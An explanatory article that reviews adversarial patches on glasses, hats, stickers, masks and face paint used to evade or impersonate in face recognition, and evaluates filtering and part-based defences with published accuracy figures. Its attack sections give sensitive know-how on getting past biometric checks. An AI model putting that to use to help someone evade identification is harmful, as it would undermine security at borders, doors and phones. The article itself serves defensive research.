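# Noise filtering and part-based recognition as defences against adversarial patches on faces

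## How face recognition decides and what an adversarial patch changes

Face recognition software identifies a person from a photograph of their face. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it at check-in and police forces use it to look for suspects. Since 2016 researchers have known that a person can mislead this software by wearing a small printed pattern on glasses, a hat, a sticker or a face mask. The pattern is called an adversarial patch. It covers a confined region of the image, and an attacker has computed its colours to change the system's output. The patch need not hide much of the face, and a human guard would usually still recognise the wearer.

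Attackers attempt either evasion or impersonation. In evasion, which much of the literature calls dodging, the wearer tries to avoid being recognised. In impersonation, the wearer tries to be recognised as a chosen other person, such as the owner of a phone or an employee with access to a building. Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to make the system give one particular answer, whereas any wrong answer is enough for evasion.

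### From a photograph to a decision

Face recognition runs in four steps. First, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions. Next, a neural network turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Finally, the system compares this embedding with one made earlier from a photograph on file and reports a match if the two are similar enough. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical system that also removes some noise around the alignment step, so cleaning a picture before recognition is already ordinary practice.

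Engineers train the network so that photographs of the same person give nearby embeddings and photographs of different people give distant ones. Any number in an embedding can depend on any pixel, because training doesn't reserve some numbers for the nose and others for the eyes. A change to the forehead alone can therefore change the whole embedding.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

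$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. The operator picks a threshold $T$, and the system accepts a match when the similarity is at least $T$.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show what a patch does. Suppose the wearer's photograph on file has the embedding (1, 0, 0), a stranger's has (0, 1, 0), and the threshold is 0.4. A new photograph of the wearer without a patch gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.7), where the last number represents lighting, expression and other differences between pictures of the same person. Its similarity to the wearer is 0.7/√0.99, or about 0.70, and its similarity to the stranger is about 0.10, so the system correctly accepts the wearer and rejects the stranger. When the wearer puts on a patch, the embedding becomes (0.3,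 0.5, 0.8). Similarity to the wearer drops to 0.30, below the threshold, and similarity to the stranger rises to 0.51, above it, so the patch achieves both evasion and impersonation. If the embedding were (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) instead, both similarities would be about 0.33, and the wearer would evade recognition without being matched to the stranger.

Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. If the operator raises it to 0.6, the impersonation in the example fails, but a patch now only has to lower the wearer's own similarity from 0.70 to just under 0.60 to evade recognition.

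The effect of a patch also depends on what the system has to decide. *FACESEC*, a framework by Tong, Chen and colleagues for testing the robustness of face recognition, separates verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, from identification, which determines who a person is. It also separates closed-set systems, whose training data include everyone they will have to recognise, from open-set systems, which must handle people absent from training. A closed-set network can pick a name from its fixed list, but an open-set system has to rely on embeddings and a threshold, as in the example above. Office doors and border gates normally use open-set systems to avoid retraining a network for every new face. Tong and colleagues found the open-set systems they tested more vulnerable than the closed-set ones under several types of attack, so results on a fixed list of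 people may overstate how well a defence works.

### What the attacker may change

Write $x$ for the original image, $p$ for the pattern, and $M$ for a matrix the size of the image that holds 1 at every pixel inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is then

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Outside the patch $x'$ equals $x$ exactly. Inside it the attacker may choose any colour a printer can produce.

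Earlier research on fooling neural networks mostly studied a different constraint, $x' = x + \delta$, where the noise $\delta$ covers the whole image but changes no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Such noise can be invisible to people. In *Adversarial Patch*, the paper that gave the patch its name, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed visible changes. They placed a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and an image classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. They warned that defences built against small changes might not work against a large change in one place.

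Faint noise also has the practical weakness that printing and scanning can obscure it. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), fooled a recogniser in every simulated attempt with noise that altered the pixels of the face by 1.7 units on average. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 units, enough to obscure such faint noise. So they put the pattern on eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, or some 3,300 of its 50,000 pixels, and let the colours there vary freely. A patch has to change the pixels it covers strongly, which gives a defender something to look for.

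### From eyeglass frames to phone screens

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of a camera. They had full access to the two networks they attacked, which were closed-set systems trained to recognise 10 and 143 people. Evasion succeeded in 80% to 100% of photographs, though one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Impersonation was much less consistent, succeeding in 16% to 100% of photographs across six pairings of wearer and target. When the network had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone, the success rate fell to zero for two of the six pairings. One of the researchers, a man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs without that requirement and in 48% with it.

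Later attacks used other objects. By 2019 researchers had used a coloured patch on a hat to mislead ArcFace, the name of a training method that is also used for the networks trained with it. Stickers for the cheeks, nose and forehead came next, and the pandemic made patterned face masks a plausible means of attack. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition from 2016 to 2024. They also report that the eyeglass method did not work against the strongest later recognisers.

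*On adversarial patches* (Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports similarity scores from attacks on ArcFace-100, a public 100-layer network. Two of the researchers acted as attackers, with full knowledge of the network and patches fitted to the wearer. Without a patch, the wearer's similarity to their own file was between 0.65 and 0.70, and their similarity to the impersonation target was below 0.30. In photographs of the printed glasses, similarity to the wearer was 0.305 and to the target 0.363. With a forehead patch, the figures were 0.323 and 0.391. A nose patch did not transfer to the physical world.

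The wearer's own similarity fell by roughly half. The target's similarity exceeded the wearer's by only 0.06 or 0.07, based on five test photographs for the glasses and three for the forehead patch. At the 0.4 threshold from the worked example, both patches would achieve evasion but not impersonation. The printed glasses also did far worse than the digital version, which reached a similarity of 0.648 to the target on the photographs used to compute its pattern.

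More recent attacks have needed less knowledge of the recogniser. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch for evasion, computed using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned for about 10,000 queries. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, another recogniser, which the attackers had not used to make the patch, failed in 92% to 99%. The FaceNet figure calls for caution, because FaceNet seems fragile to foreign material of many kinds, while ArcFace needed a computed pattern. In simulation, pasting a piece of a stranger's forehead onto the picture, which makes a crude composite face (one assembled from regions of two or more people), defeated FaceNet in 68% of cases and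 ArcFace in only 6%.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) then attacked a commercial face recognition camera they knew nothing about. They computed patches on three public recognisers, hoping the effect would carry over to the camera. Five volunteers held a phone showing the patch near the mouth, and the camera failed to identify them in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version. Patches from earlier methods, shown on the same screen, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. The camera still recognised the volunteers when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, so the phone itself did not cause the failures. However, five people is a small sample, and holding a phone to one's face at a door is conspicuous.

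*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these recent trials and the most modest effect. The researchers painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. Face paint is less confined than a patch, but both attacks are designed on a computer and then have to work on a real face. Averaged over ten recognisers, accuracy fell from 99.5% without paint to 80.2% with the most effective pattern and 94.9% with a random one. Five of the recognisers stayed above 90% even against the most effective pattern, while the weakest fell below 50%. Simulation had predicted an average of 26% for that pattern, so anyone relying only on simulated results would greatly overestimate such attacks. However, several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, which the researchers tentatively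 attribute to a stricter threshold.

Evasion can therefore work in the physical world, but its success varies and depends heavily on the recogniser. None of these three recent studies tried to impersonate a chosen person. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that flat accessories work less well on commercial systems, and that anti-spoofing checks, which look for signs that a face is not live, can detect them. It also describes three-dimensional printed surfaces that got past several commercial anti-spoofing checks.

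### What the attacker knows about the defence

Researchers commonly rank attackers by how much they know about the recogniser. A white-box attacker has the whole network, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs and often has to compute the patch on a substitute network. Tong and colleagues found that knowing the network's architecture helps a black-box attacker much more than knowing its training data.

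Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. An unaware attacker optimises the patch against the recogniser alone, while an adaptive attacker optimises it against both the recogniser and the defence. Let $f$ be the network, $x'$ the patched image, $e$ the wearer's embedding on file and $D$ a step that cleans the image before recognition. To evade recognition, the unaware attacker lowers $\cos(f(x'), e)$, while the adaptive attacker lowers $\cos(f(D(x')), e)$, which is the quantity the defended system computes.

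The unaware attacker is a realistic threat, since all the physical tests above involved one, and an attacker facing a sealed commercial camera may have no way to learn what it does. But a defence that works only while its design stays secret offers little protection for a border or a bank. Tong and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks have broken many of the defences proposed for face recognition, most of which were designed to stop faint digital noise.

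### How to score a defence

A defence can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images without an attack, shows whether the defence has damaged ordinary recognition. A false alarm occurs when the defence reports a patch on an honest user, perhaps because of patterned glasses or a scarf. Even a low false alarm rate can cause a queue at a busy gate.

Researchers usually report verification performance as the true acceptance rate at a fixed false acceptance rate. The true acceptance rate is the share of genuine pairs, two photographs of one person, that reach the threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of pairs from different people that reach it. Researchers fix the false acceptance rate because any system can accept every genuine pair if the threshold is low enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor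 Test* (2020) uses the closely related terms false match rate and false non-match rate, and treats both as functions of the threshold $T$.

Commercial systems operate at very low false match rates. Biometric Update, in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026), reported that one mid-ranking algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of one in a million, which means a true acceptance rate of about 98.9%. A defence that lowered this acceptance rate by two percentage points would nearly triple the number of honest users turned away.

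One defence is to filter the photograph before recognition by smoothing, covering or repainting anything that looks like a patch. Another is to score the eyes, nose and mouth separately and then combine the scores, to keep one corrupted region from deciding the result.

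## The case for removing visible noise before recognition

The case for filtering is that a patch strongly changes the pixels it covers. It usually adds sharp edges and dense, high-contrast detail, which are rare on a cheek or forehead. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that patches concentrate high-frequency noise, meaning colour that changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, in one part of the image. They argued that a filter could suppress such regions with little harm to recognition, which depends mostly on the smoother areas.

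Filters had already done badly against faint noise across the whole image once attackers took them into account. In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) argued that filtering deserved another try against patches, because strong changes in one small region give the defender a clearer signal.

A filter changes only the picture, so an operator can in principle add one without retraining or replacing the recogniser. This matters to anyone who has bought a commercial system and cannot access the network inside it.

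Except where noted, the attackers in the tests below were unaware of the filter, which is the easier case for the defender.

### Smoothing and compression

JPEG compression, commonly used to store photographs, was among the first filters researchers tried. JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at a lower resolution and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns of different strengths, from broad gradations to fine stripes. It then divides each strength by a constant and rounds to the nearest whole number, which removes the weakest patterns.

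Suppose JPEG divides a stripe's strength by a constant of 20 and rounds the result. A stripe of strength 4 from faint noise becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0, so the stripe disappears. A stripe of strength 88 from a patch becomes 4.4, which rounds to 4. When software opens the file, it multiplies the 4 by 20 and restores the stripe at strength 80. JPEG therefore removes faint noise much better than bold patches. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) lists JPEG compression and similar techniques among the available defences, but the successes it cites for image transformations involved photographs of objects and attacks that slightly change the whole image.

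Naseer and colleagues tested JPEG compression against adversarial patches on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. Their classifier was right 75.61% of the time without an attack and 11.00% of the time when a patch covered about 2% of the image. Light compression raised accuracy under attack only to 18.14%. The heaviest compression they tried raised it to 53.10% but lowered accuracy without an attack to 60.25%.

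Feature squeezing removes information in other ways. One version reduces the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 8 per channel, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. In the same test, cutting the colours to 8 levels left accuracy at 13.4%, hardly better than no defence, probably because bold colours survive rounding. The median filter raised accuracy to 63.90%, with clean accuracy of 70.59%. It discards pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, and patches contain many such pixels.

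Local Gradients Smoothing, the method that Naseer and colleagues proposed, acts only where the picture looks suspicious. For each pixel, the filter measures the gradient, which is how quickly the image changes horizontally and vertically at that point. It rescales the gradients so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If $x$ is the pixel's value, $g$ its rescaled gradient and $\lambda$ a strength that the operator chooses, the new value is

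$$x_{\text{new}} = x\,(1-\lambda g)$$

with $\lambda g$ held between 0 and 1. Take a bright pixel inside a patch, with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.45, and set $\lambda$ to 2. The filter multiplies 0.9 by 1 − 0.9, which gives 0.09, so the pixel becomes almost black. Any pixel with a gradient of 0.5 or more becomes completely black.

Doing this to every pixel would also darken ordinary detail, so the filter divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and changes only those whose average gradient exceeds 0.1. A pixel of smooth skin with a gradient of 0.03 is normally in a block below that limit, so it keeps its value.

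At $\lambda$ = 2.3, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.90% with the 2% patch and 69.37% with a patch twice that size. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 4.5 points, to 71.05%. The filter also restored the right answer in 90.5% of 1,000 images attacked with the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues, which covered about 10% of the image. The median filter did so in 49.1% of them and JPEG in 45%.

These results are strong, but faces are harder to filter than most objects because eyelashes, eyebrows and the line of the lips also have sharp edges, and a recogniser needs them. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran several filters on photographs that FaceNet recognised correctly, taken from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face images. With no patch present, accuracy fell from 100% to 60.9% with Local Gradients Smoothing and to 44.1% with JPEG. Kang and colleagues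 attribute such losses to processing the entire image, which disrupts the small local features that the recogniser relies on.

Local Gradients Smoothing did better in that test when the face carried a patch, at 71.9%, than when it did not. The rescaling step may explain this. It sets the largest gradient in every image to 1, even when the image contains nothing suspicious. A patch with sharper edges than the face therefore lowers the face's rescaled gradients, and the filter darkens the face less. Suppose the edge of an eyelid has a raw gradient of 0.2, the strongest edge in the clean photograph has 0.4, and the smallest gradient is 0. The eyelid's rescaled gradient is 0.5, and with $\lambda$ = 2 the filter can turn it black. If a patch with a raw gradient of 1 is added, the eyelid's rescaled gradient falls to 0.2, and it keeps 60% of its brightness.

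FaceNet may be unusually fragile, as its failures with pasted pieces of forehead also suggested. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested the two filters on a system that had to recognise 100 people. Clean accuracy was 88.57% with JPEG and 87.59% with Local Gradients Smoothing, compared with 89.43% for an ordinarily trained recogniser with no filter. The accuracy lost to smoothing therefore depends heavily on the recognition network.

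An operator can also use smoothing to detect attacks. In this method, called feature squeezing, the system runs recognition on both the original photograph and a smoothed copy, and flags the photograph if the results differ. The method assumes that smoothing destroys the details a patch depends on but leaves a real face recognisable. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) tested feature squeezing on VGG-Face, a widely used recogniser, with 100 attacked images for each attack and setting. It detected 71% to 77% of patches and 58% to 73% of adversarial eyeglasses, depending on which person the attacker tried to impersonate. It did worse against several kinds of fainter noise, detecting as little as 20%, which supports the view that patches are easier to detect.

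However, it raised false alarms on 23.32% of ordinary photographs, and on 28.43% of those from a second collection. If one visitor in a thousand wore a patch, a guard would face more than 200 false alarms for each attacker caught. Tao and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and had to recreate the eyeglass attack themselves, so a better-tuned version of squeezing might perform somewhat better. They suspect that squeezing disturbs simple features, such as colour depth, that are also needed to recognise ordinary faces.

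How well smoothing works also depends on the attack, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In the 100-person test, accuracy with JPEG against eyeglass patches was 29.96% for a standard attack and 6.99% for TAP, an attack that varies the input while computing the patch so that it will work on other recognisers. This suggests a general weakness, because a patch for use in the real world has to work when printed, seen from a distance and slightly blurred by the camera, which gives its maker reason to avoid relying on fine detail. Such a patch may get through a smoothing filter even if it wasn't designed to.

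### Finding the patch and covering it

If smoothing the whole picture damages the face, a defence can instead find the patch and remove only that. Hayes's method looks for the area with the most influence on the model's output. Later papers call the method Digital Watermarking because Hayes compares a patch to a watermark that the defender wants to erase.

The filter first runs the picture through the network to get a prediction. It then works backwards through the network to find how strongly each pixel affected that prediction, which gives a saliency map. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but with a patch they form a dense cluster. The filter keeps the pixels above a threshold, fills small holes, discards clusters that are too small and covers the remaining ones. It then runs the covered picture through the network again. The method needs access to the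 recogniser's inner workings but does not change them.

Hayes tested the filter on 400 ImageNet photographs. Against one targeted attack, in which the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance, it restored the right answer in 98.0% of attacked images when the patch covered 2% of the picture. The rate fell to 93.4% for patches covering 5%, 67.2% for 10% and 15.3% for 25%. The eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues covered about 6.5%, near the size at which the filter's success rate begins to drop sharply.

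The filter was worse at finding weaker attacks. With a 2% patch, it succeeded in only 63.0% of cases when the attacker accepted any wrong answer and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. A barely successful patch does not dominate the saliency map the way a powerful one does. This matters for faces because an attacker trying to evade recognition also needs only a wrong answer.

The method has a more basic flaw. When an image has no patch, the most influential area is often the object itself, and the filter covers it. In a face, that area is likely to be the eyes or another feature that identifies the person. Hayes reported that the filter caused errors on 12% of clean images. On the full ImageNet validation set, Naseer and colleagues measured 52.77% accuracy on clean images, lower than the 67.70% they measured with a small patch present. Kang and colleagues reported clean accuracy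 of 37.1% on FaceNet.

Hayes also tested an easier version in which the filter was given the patch's location and filled the area from the surrounding pixels. With a patch covering a quarter of the image, this version restored the right answer in 68.5% of cases, compared with 15.3% when the filter had to find the patch itself. The two versions repair the image differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that finding large patches is harder than repairing the image once they are found.

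In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a separate network to find patches. Their filter protects object detectors, which locate objects such as cars and people in a scene. Its first part, a type of network called a U-Net, labels each pixel of an image as patch or background. They trained the U-Net on 55,000 attacked images and then on patches designed to fool it, so that it would learn to recognise anything resembling a patch.

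The second part completes the shape, because a segmenter rarely marks every pixel correctly and the pixels it misses can still influence the recogniser. If the defender assumes that the patch is a square, the filter can compare the marked pixels with every possible square of a given size. It divides the number of pixels on which they disagree by the area of the square, then covers every square for which this fraction is at or below a limit. Suppose a patch measures 100 by 100 pixels and the segmenter's marks disagree with it on 2,000 pixels. The fraction is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2, so with a limit of 0.2 or more the filter will cover the entire patch.

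On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the filter left the detector's score on clean images unchanged at 49.0 out of 100. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels reduced the unprotected score to 14.4, and Segment and Complete restored it to 45.0. JPEG reached 37.2 and Local Gradients Smoothing 35.2. JPEG did fairly well here but poorly on ImageNet, so rankings from one task may not carry over to another.

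Liu, Levine and colleagues also tested photographs of printed patches. The filter reduced the attackers' success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, but the test set contained only 138 photographs, so this was a drop from 11 successful attacks to 3.

### A segmenter trained on faces

RADAP adapts the same approach to faces. Liu, Shen and colleagues aimed to handle patches of any shape, since an attacker might choose glasses, a sticker, a hat or something the defender has never seen. They first generate random shapes. The generator starts with random numbers that represent waves of different widths, weakens the narrow waves and combines all the waves into a cloudy grey image. It then keeps only the brightest part, which leaves one or more irregular blobs that differ each time.

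The researchers trained the recogniser on faces with blobs blanked out, so that it would learn to identify people from what remained visible. They also filled blobs covering 2% to 30% of the image with adversarial patterns and used these pictures to train a U-Net segmenter. They stopped each attack after a random number of steps, between 1 and 1,000, so that the training pictures included both crude and highly refined patterns.

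RADAP also trains its segmenter with a heavier penalty for mistakes at the patch's boundary. It multiplies the penalty for each wrongly labelled pixel by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ measures how sharply the true outline changes at that pixel and $\beta$ is set to 1. Away from the boundary, $d$ is 0 and the weight is 1. Along a straight vertical edge, the published formula gives $d$ = 4, so a mistake there counts $e^4$, or about 55, times as much as one in the middle of the patch.

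The segmenter marks the suspected patch, the filter covers it, and the recogniser identifies the covered face. A further step replaces the exact outline of the marked area with squares on a grid. This step is meant to counter attackers who know about the segmenter, but it slightly lowers accuracy against most patches from attackers who don't know about it.

The results below are from the closed-set test with 100 people, in which the attacker was trying to evade recognition. Each figure is the percentage of photographs that the system identified correctly. Eyeglass patches reduced the accuracy of an ordinary recogniser with no defence to 0.00%, and stickers reduced it to 0.04%.

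| Filter | No attack | Sticker | Eyeglasses | Face mask | Irregular blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 88.57 | 32.44 | 29.96 | 0.02 | 14.19 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 87.59 | 60.75 | 47.26 | 13.35 | 22.40 |
| Segment and Complete | 92.97 | 90.66 | 30.76 | 79.24 | 21.83 |
| RADAP without its grid | 94.00 | 92.55 | 91.39 | 87.46 | 78.86 |

RADAP's result for eyeglasses is the most impressive, because its training shapes did not include eyeglass frames. The irregular blobs are a less independent test, since the segmenter trained on shapes from the same generator. The filter also worked in other conditions not covered by its training. The segmenter was trained only on evasion attacks against one recogniser, MobileFaceNet, but accuracy with eyeglass patches was 91.42% against impersonation attacks, and 93.87% and 91.25% with two recognisers of different design. TAP, the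 attack that had almost defeated JPEG, reduced accuracy only to 89.96%.

These tests took place entirely on a computer, and by default the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A printed patch has no such limit. Bolder colours might strengthen the attack, but they might also make the patch easier to find, so the effect on RADAP is hard to predict.

RADAP also weakens the claim that an operator can add a filter without changing the recogniser. When Liu, Shen and colleagues combined their segmenter with an ordinary recogniser, accuracy against eyeglasses was 63.81%. Training the recogniser on faces with rectangles blanked out raised this to 88.62%, and training it on irregular blobs raised it to 91.39%. The segmenter alone still helped a great deal, since accuracy without it was zero. But more than a quarter of the photographs were recognised correctly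 only with both the segmenter and a retrained recogniser. Segment and Complete depended on retraining even more. Its 30.76% in the table came with a recogniser trained on rectangles, and its accuracy with an ordinary one was only 3.69%.

### Why the shape of the patch matters

Segment and Complete defended against stickers almost as well as RADAP but failed on most eyeglass patches. The difference was larger in the open-set test, where Liu, Shen and colleagues measured the true acceptance rate at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand. On ArcMob, a small recogniser trained with the ArcFace method, Segment and Complete accepted 98.16% of genuine pairs without an attack and 96.96% with stickers. With eyeglass patches it accepted 0.00%, while RADAP without its grid accepted 83.93%.

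With Segment and Complete, all five open-set recognisers, including ArcMob, accepted at least 96.96% of genuine pairs with stickers but at most 6.46% with eyeglasses. On ArcMob, even JPEG did better with eyeglasses, at 8.36%.

The assumption of a square patch probably explains much of this. Frames that cover 6.5% of the 112 by 112 pixel images used in these tests contain about 800 pixels. If the frames are 80 pixels wide, a square that encloses them contains 6,400. Even if the segmenter marks the frames perfectly, the marked area differs from the square on 5,600 pixels, or 0.875 of the square. That fraction would be 1 if the segmenter had found nothing at all. A limit strict enough to rule out patches that don't exist would therefore also leave the frames uncompleted. Loosening it enough to include the frames would produce a square that covers both eyes.

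One comparison supports this explanation. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a version of their own segmenter on adversarial rectangles, with the ordinary penalty for mistakes and no step to complete squares. It reached 65.87% against irregular blobs. Segment and Complete, paired with a recogniser trained on covered faces, reached 24.09% against the same kind of blobs. The two segmenters differed in other ways too, so the test does not isolate the completion step, but training on simple shapes cannot fully explain the lower result.

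Small segmentation errors also leave a larger share of a thin shape visible. A square sticker of 28 by 28 pixels has nearly the same area as the frames. If the segmenter misses a border one pixel wide, 108 of the sticker's 784 pixels remain visible, or about 14%. If the frames are four pixels wide and the segmenter misses one pixel on each side, half of the pattern remains visible.

This is why RADAP gives boundaries extra weight, though how much this helps depends on the training shapes. The extra weight raised accuracy against irregular blobs from 65.87% to 77.57% when the segmenter was trained on rectangles, but only from 78.76% to 78.86% when it was trained on irregular blobs. In the second case, the segmenter had apparently already learned to follow irregular outlines from the varied training shapes.

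A patch's shape also determines which features it hides. A sticker on the cheek leaves the eyes, nose and mouth visible, whereas a face mask covers the lower half of the face. With face-mask patches, even RADAP accepted only 66.30% of genuine pairs on ArcMob. The rate was higher with larger recognisers, reaching 95.56% on the best of the five. That recogniser, a transformer, accepted 91.00% of genuine pairs with eyeglass patches when JPEG compression was the only defence. The paper does not report open-set figures without a defence, so the recogniser may contribute more to these results than the filter does.

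The acceptance rates would also be lower at the one-in-a-million false acceptance rate common in commercial comparisons, because a stricter threshold requires a closer match, which is harder to reach when a cover hides part of the face.

### Repainting the face

Covering a patch leaves a blank area, which an ordinary recogniser may handle badly, so some filters fill the area with plausible image content. An earlier method, Jedi, looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict, and uses a network trained to reconstruct images to fill them in. More recent filters use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and are the networks behind many image generators.

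The simplest way to use a diffusion model is to add noise to the photograph and have the model remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well. This works against faint adversarial noise. Kang and colleagues found that it fails against patches because any noise strong enough to erase the patch also erases the structure of the picture.

They noticed, however, that a moderate amount of noise affects the patch and the background differently. The model restores the background well, but it cannot produce a consistent, natural-looking version of the patch, so two restorations of the same picture differ most there. Their filter, DIFFender, uses this difference to find the patch.

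The filter first adds noise to the image at about half strength. It then makes two quick restorations, one guided by a short text prompt and the other by an empty prompt, and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this comparison three times, averages the differences, keeps the areas above a threshold and enlarges them slightly. If it finds a patch, it runs the full diffusion process to repaint that area. Repainting takes several times longer than the search, but most honest users would never trigger it. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts on eight attacked images of objects and did not adjust the filter for faces.

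On Labeled Faces in the Wild, DIFFender left FaceNet's accuracy on clean images at 100%. Kang and colleagues then tested two attacks. The first computes both the pattern and its position. Under this attack, accuracy was 56.3% without a defence, 77.3% with Segment and Complete and 81.1% with DIFFender. The second places realistic stickers and searches only for the most damaging position. Covering the stickers with Segment and Complete raised accuracy only from 42.8% to 43.2%, while DIFFender raised it to 60.7%. Kang and colleagues do not say whether the attacker allowed for the filter in this test, so the results may not be directly comparable with RADAP's.

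The argument for filtering is weaker against the realistic stickers, because they need not contain the dense, noisy detail that most filters look for. A diffusion model can detect something out of place even when it doesn't look like noise. Still, DIFFender left nearly two in five attacked faces unrecognised. An extended account, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), gives the same face results and includes physical trials with stickers on objects. In one trial, accuracy with the filter was between 73.8% and 80.9%, depending on the camera's angle and distance.

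*DisPatch* (2025) describes a filter that uses a diffusion model to regenerate the entire image, then corrects the result to preserve the original content. This avoids the initial guess about the patch's location that causes problems for Digital Watermarking and Segment and Complete. But DisPatch protects object detectors, which only need to detect that a person is present. A face recogniser has to tell one person from another, and a diffusion model that repaints an eye has no record of the wearer's own eye. The resulting face may look convincing but no longer be close enough to the one on file to match.

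## The case for recognising facial parts separately

A filter has to find the patch, and covering or repainting that area may remove something the recogniser needs. Part-based recognition leaves the patch in the picture but scores each facial region separately. The patch should then corrupt only the scores of the regions it touches, and the scores of the other regions can outweigh them.

The argument for recognising facial parts separately is older than adversarial patches. In *A Component-based Framework for Face Detection and Identification*, Heisele, Serre and Poggio (2006) argued that anything hiding part of a face affects only a few regions at a time, so a system could cope by using a rule that tolerates a few wrong inputs, such as a vote. An adversarial patch is harder to handle than a scarf because it can make a region look like a chosen person as well as hide the wearer.

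### Part-based recognition before deep learning

Heisele and colleagues used 14 overlapping regions, including the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils, cheeks and corners of the mouth. To set each region, their algorithm started with a small rectangle around a chosen point and enlarged it one pixel at a time, in whichever direction left the fewest errors. They added a fifteenth region that covered much of the face. A separate classifier judged each region, and a final step combined the 15 results.

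They tested the system on 2,000 images of ten people in varied poses and lighting. A majority vote identified 86.80% correctly, compared with 63.40% for the best system that treated the face as a whole. Another classifier, trained to combine the 15 results, reached 89.25%.

When the researchers located the face by its parts but identified it from the single large region, accuracy was 77.90%, so more than half of the improvement over the whole-face system seems to come from locating the face more precisely. Modern recognisers already get this precision by aligning the face by its landmarks.

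The researchers then pasted a plain grey rectangle at a random place in each image. The part-based system scored 69.0%, down about 20 points, and the whole-face system scored 54.65%, down about 9. Heisele and colleagues had expected the part-based system to have a larger lead. They suggested that the regions were too large and overlapped too much, so even a small rectangle could affect several of them.

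About half of the loss came from misplacing the regions. When the researchers took the positions from the unobstructed images, accuracy rose to 79.65%. A patch can therefore impair recognition of a region it doesn't cover by causing the system to misplace that region.

A later method handled obstructions better. *Robust Face Recognition by Constrained Part-based Alignment* (2015) reports recognition rates above 90% on frontal photographs of 249 people when random blocks covered up to 30% of the face. A competing method fell below 90% when the blocks covered 10%.

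Whole-face embeddings nevertheless replaced these systems, partly because they are easier to extend to new people. An embedding network needs no new training to add a person, whereas Heisele and colleagues had to train classifiers to separate each of only ten people from the other nine. To get enough examples, they fitted a three-dimensional head model to three photographs of each person and generated thousands of artificial images.

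Speed was another obstacle to part-based recognition. In *Rotation Invariant Real-time Face Detection and Recognition System*, Ho (2001) found a part-based method more accurate on faces turned by up to about 40 degrees, but too slow for live video, so he used the whole face in the working system. Faster computers have made this less of a problem.

Dividing the face can also discard useful information. *On effective human robot interaction based on recognition and association* (2018) reports that, on a small public collection of faces, voting among the eyes, nose and mouth gave good results with SIFT, a method that describes distinctive local points, but reduced accuracy with two older methods that summarise patterns of pixels. Deep networks then raised the standard for accuracy, and *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and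 colleagues, 2022) attributes the decline of part-based object recognition to its inability to match them.

### How many corrupted regions a vote can survive

Suppose the system divides a face into $n$ regions and a patch corrupts $f$ of them. In the worst case, all the corrupted regions vote for the same wrong person. If every untouched region votes correctly, the true identity gets $n-f$ votes and keeps its majority only if

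$$n-f>f,\quad\text{or}\quad n>2f$$

With five regions (two eyes, nose, mouth and chin), the system can tolerate two corrupted ones. Patterned glasses that affect only the eyes corrupt two of the five votes, so the three correct votes still decide the result. A patterned face mask covers the nose, mouth and chin, which corrupts three votes and defeats the system. A system with only three regions can tolerate one corrupted region.

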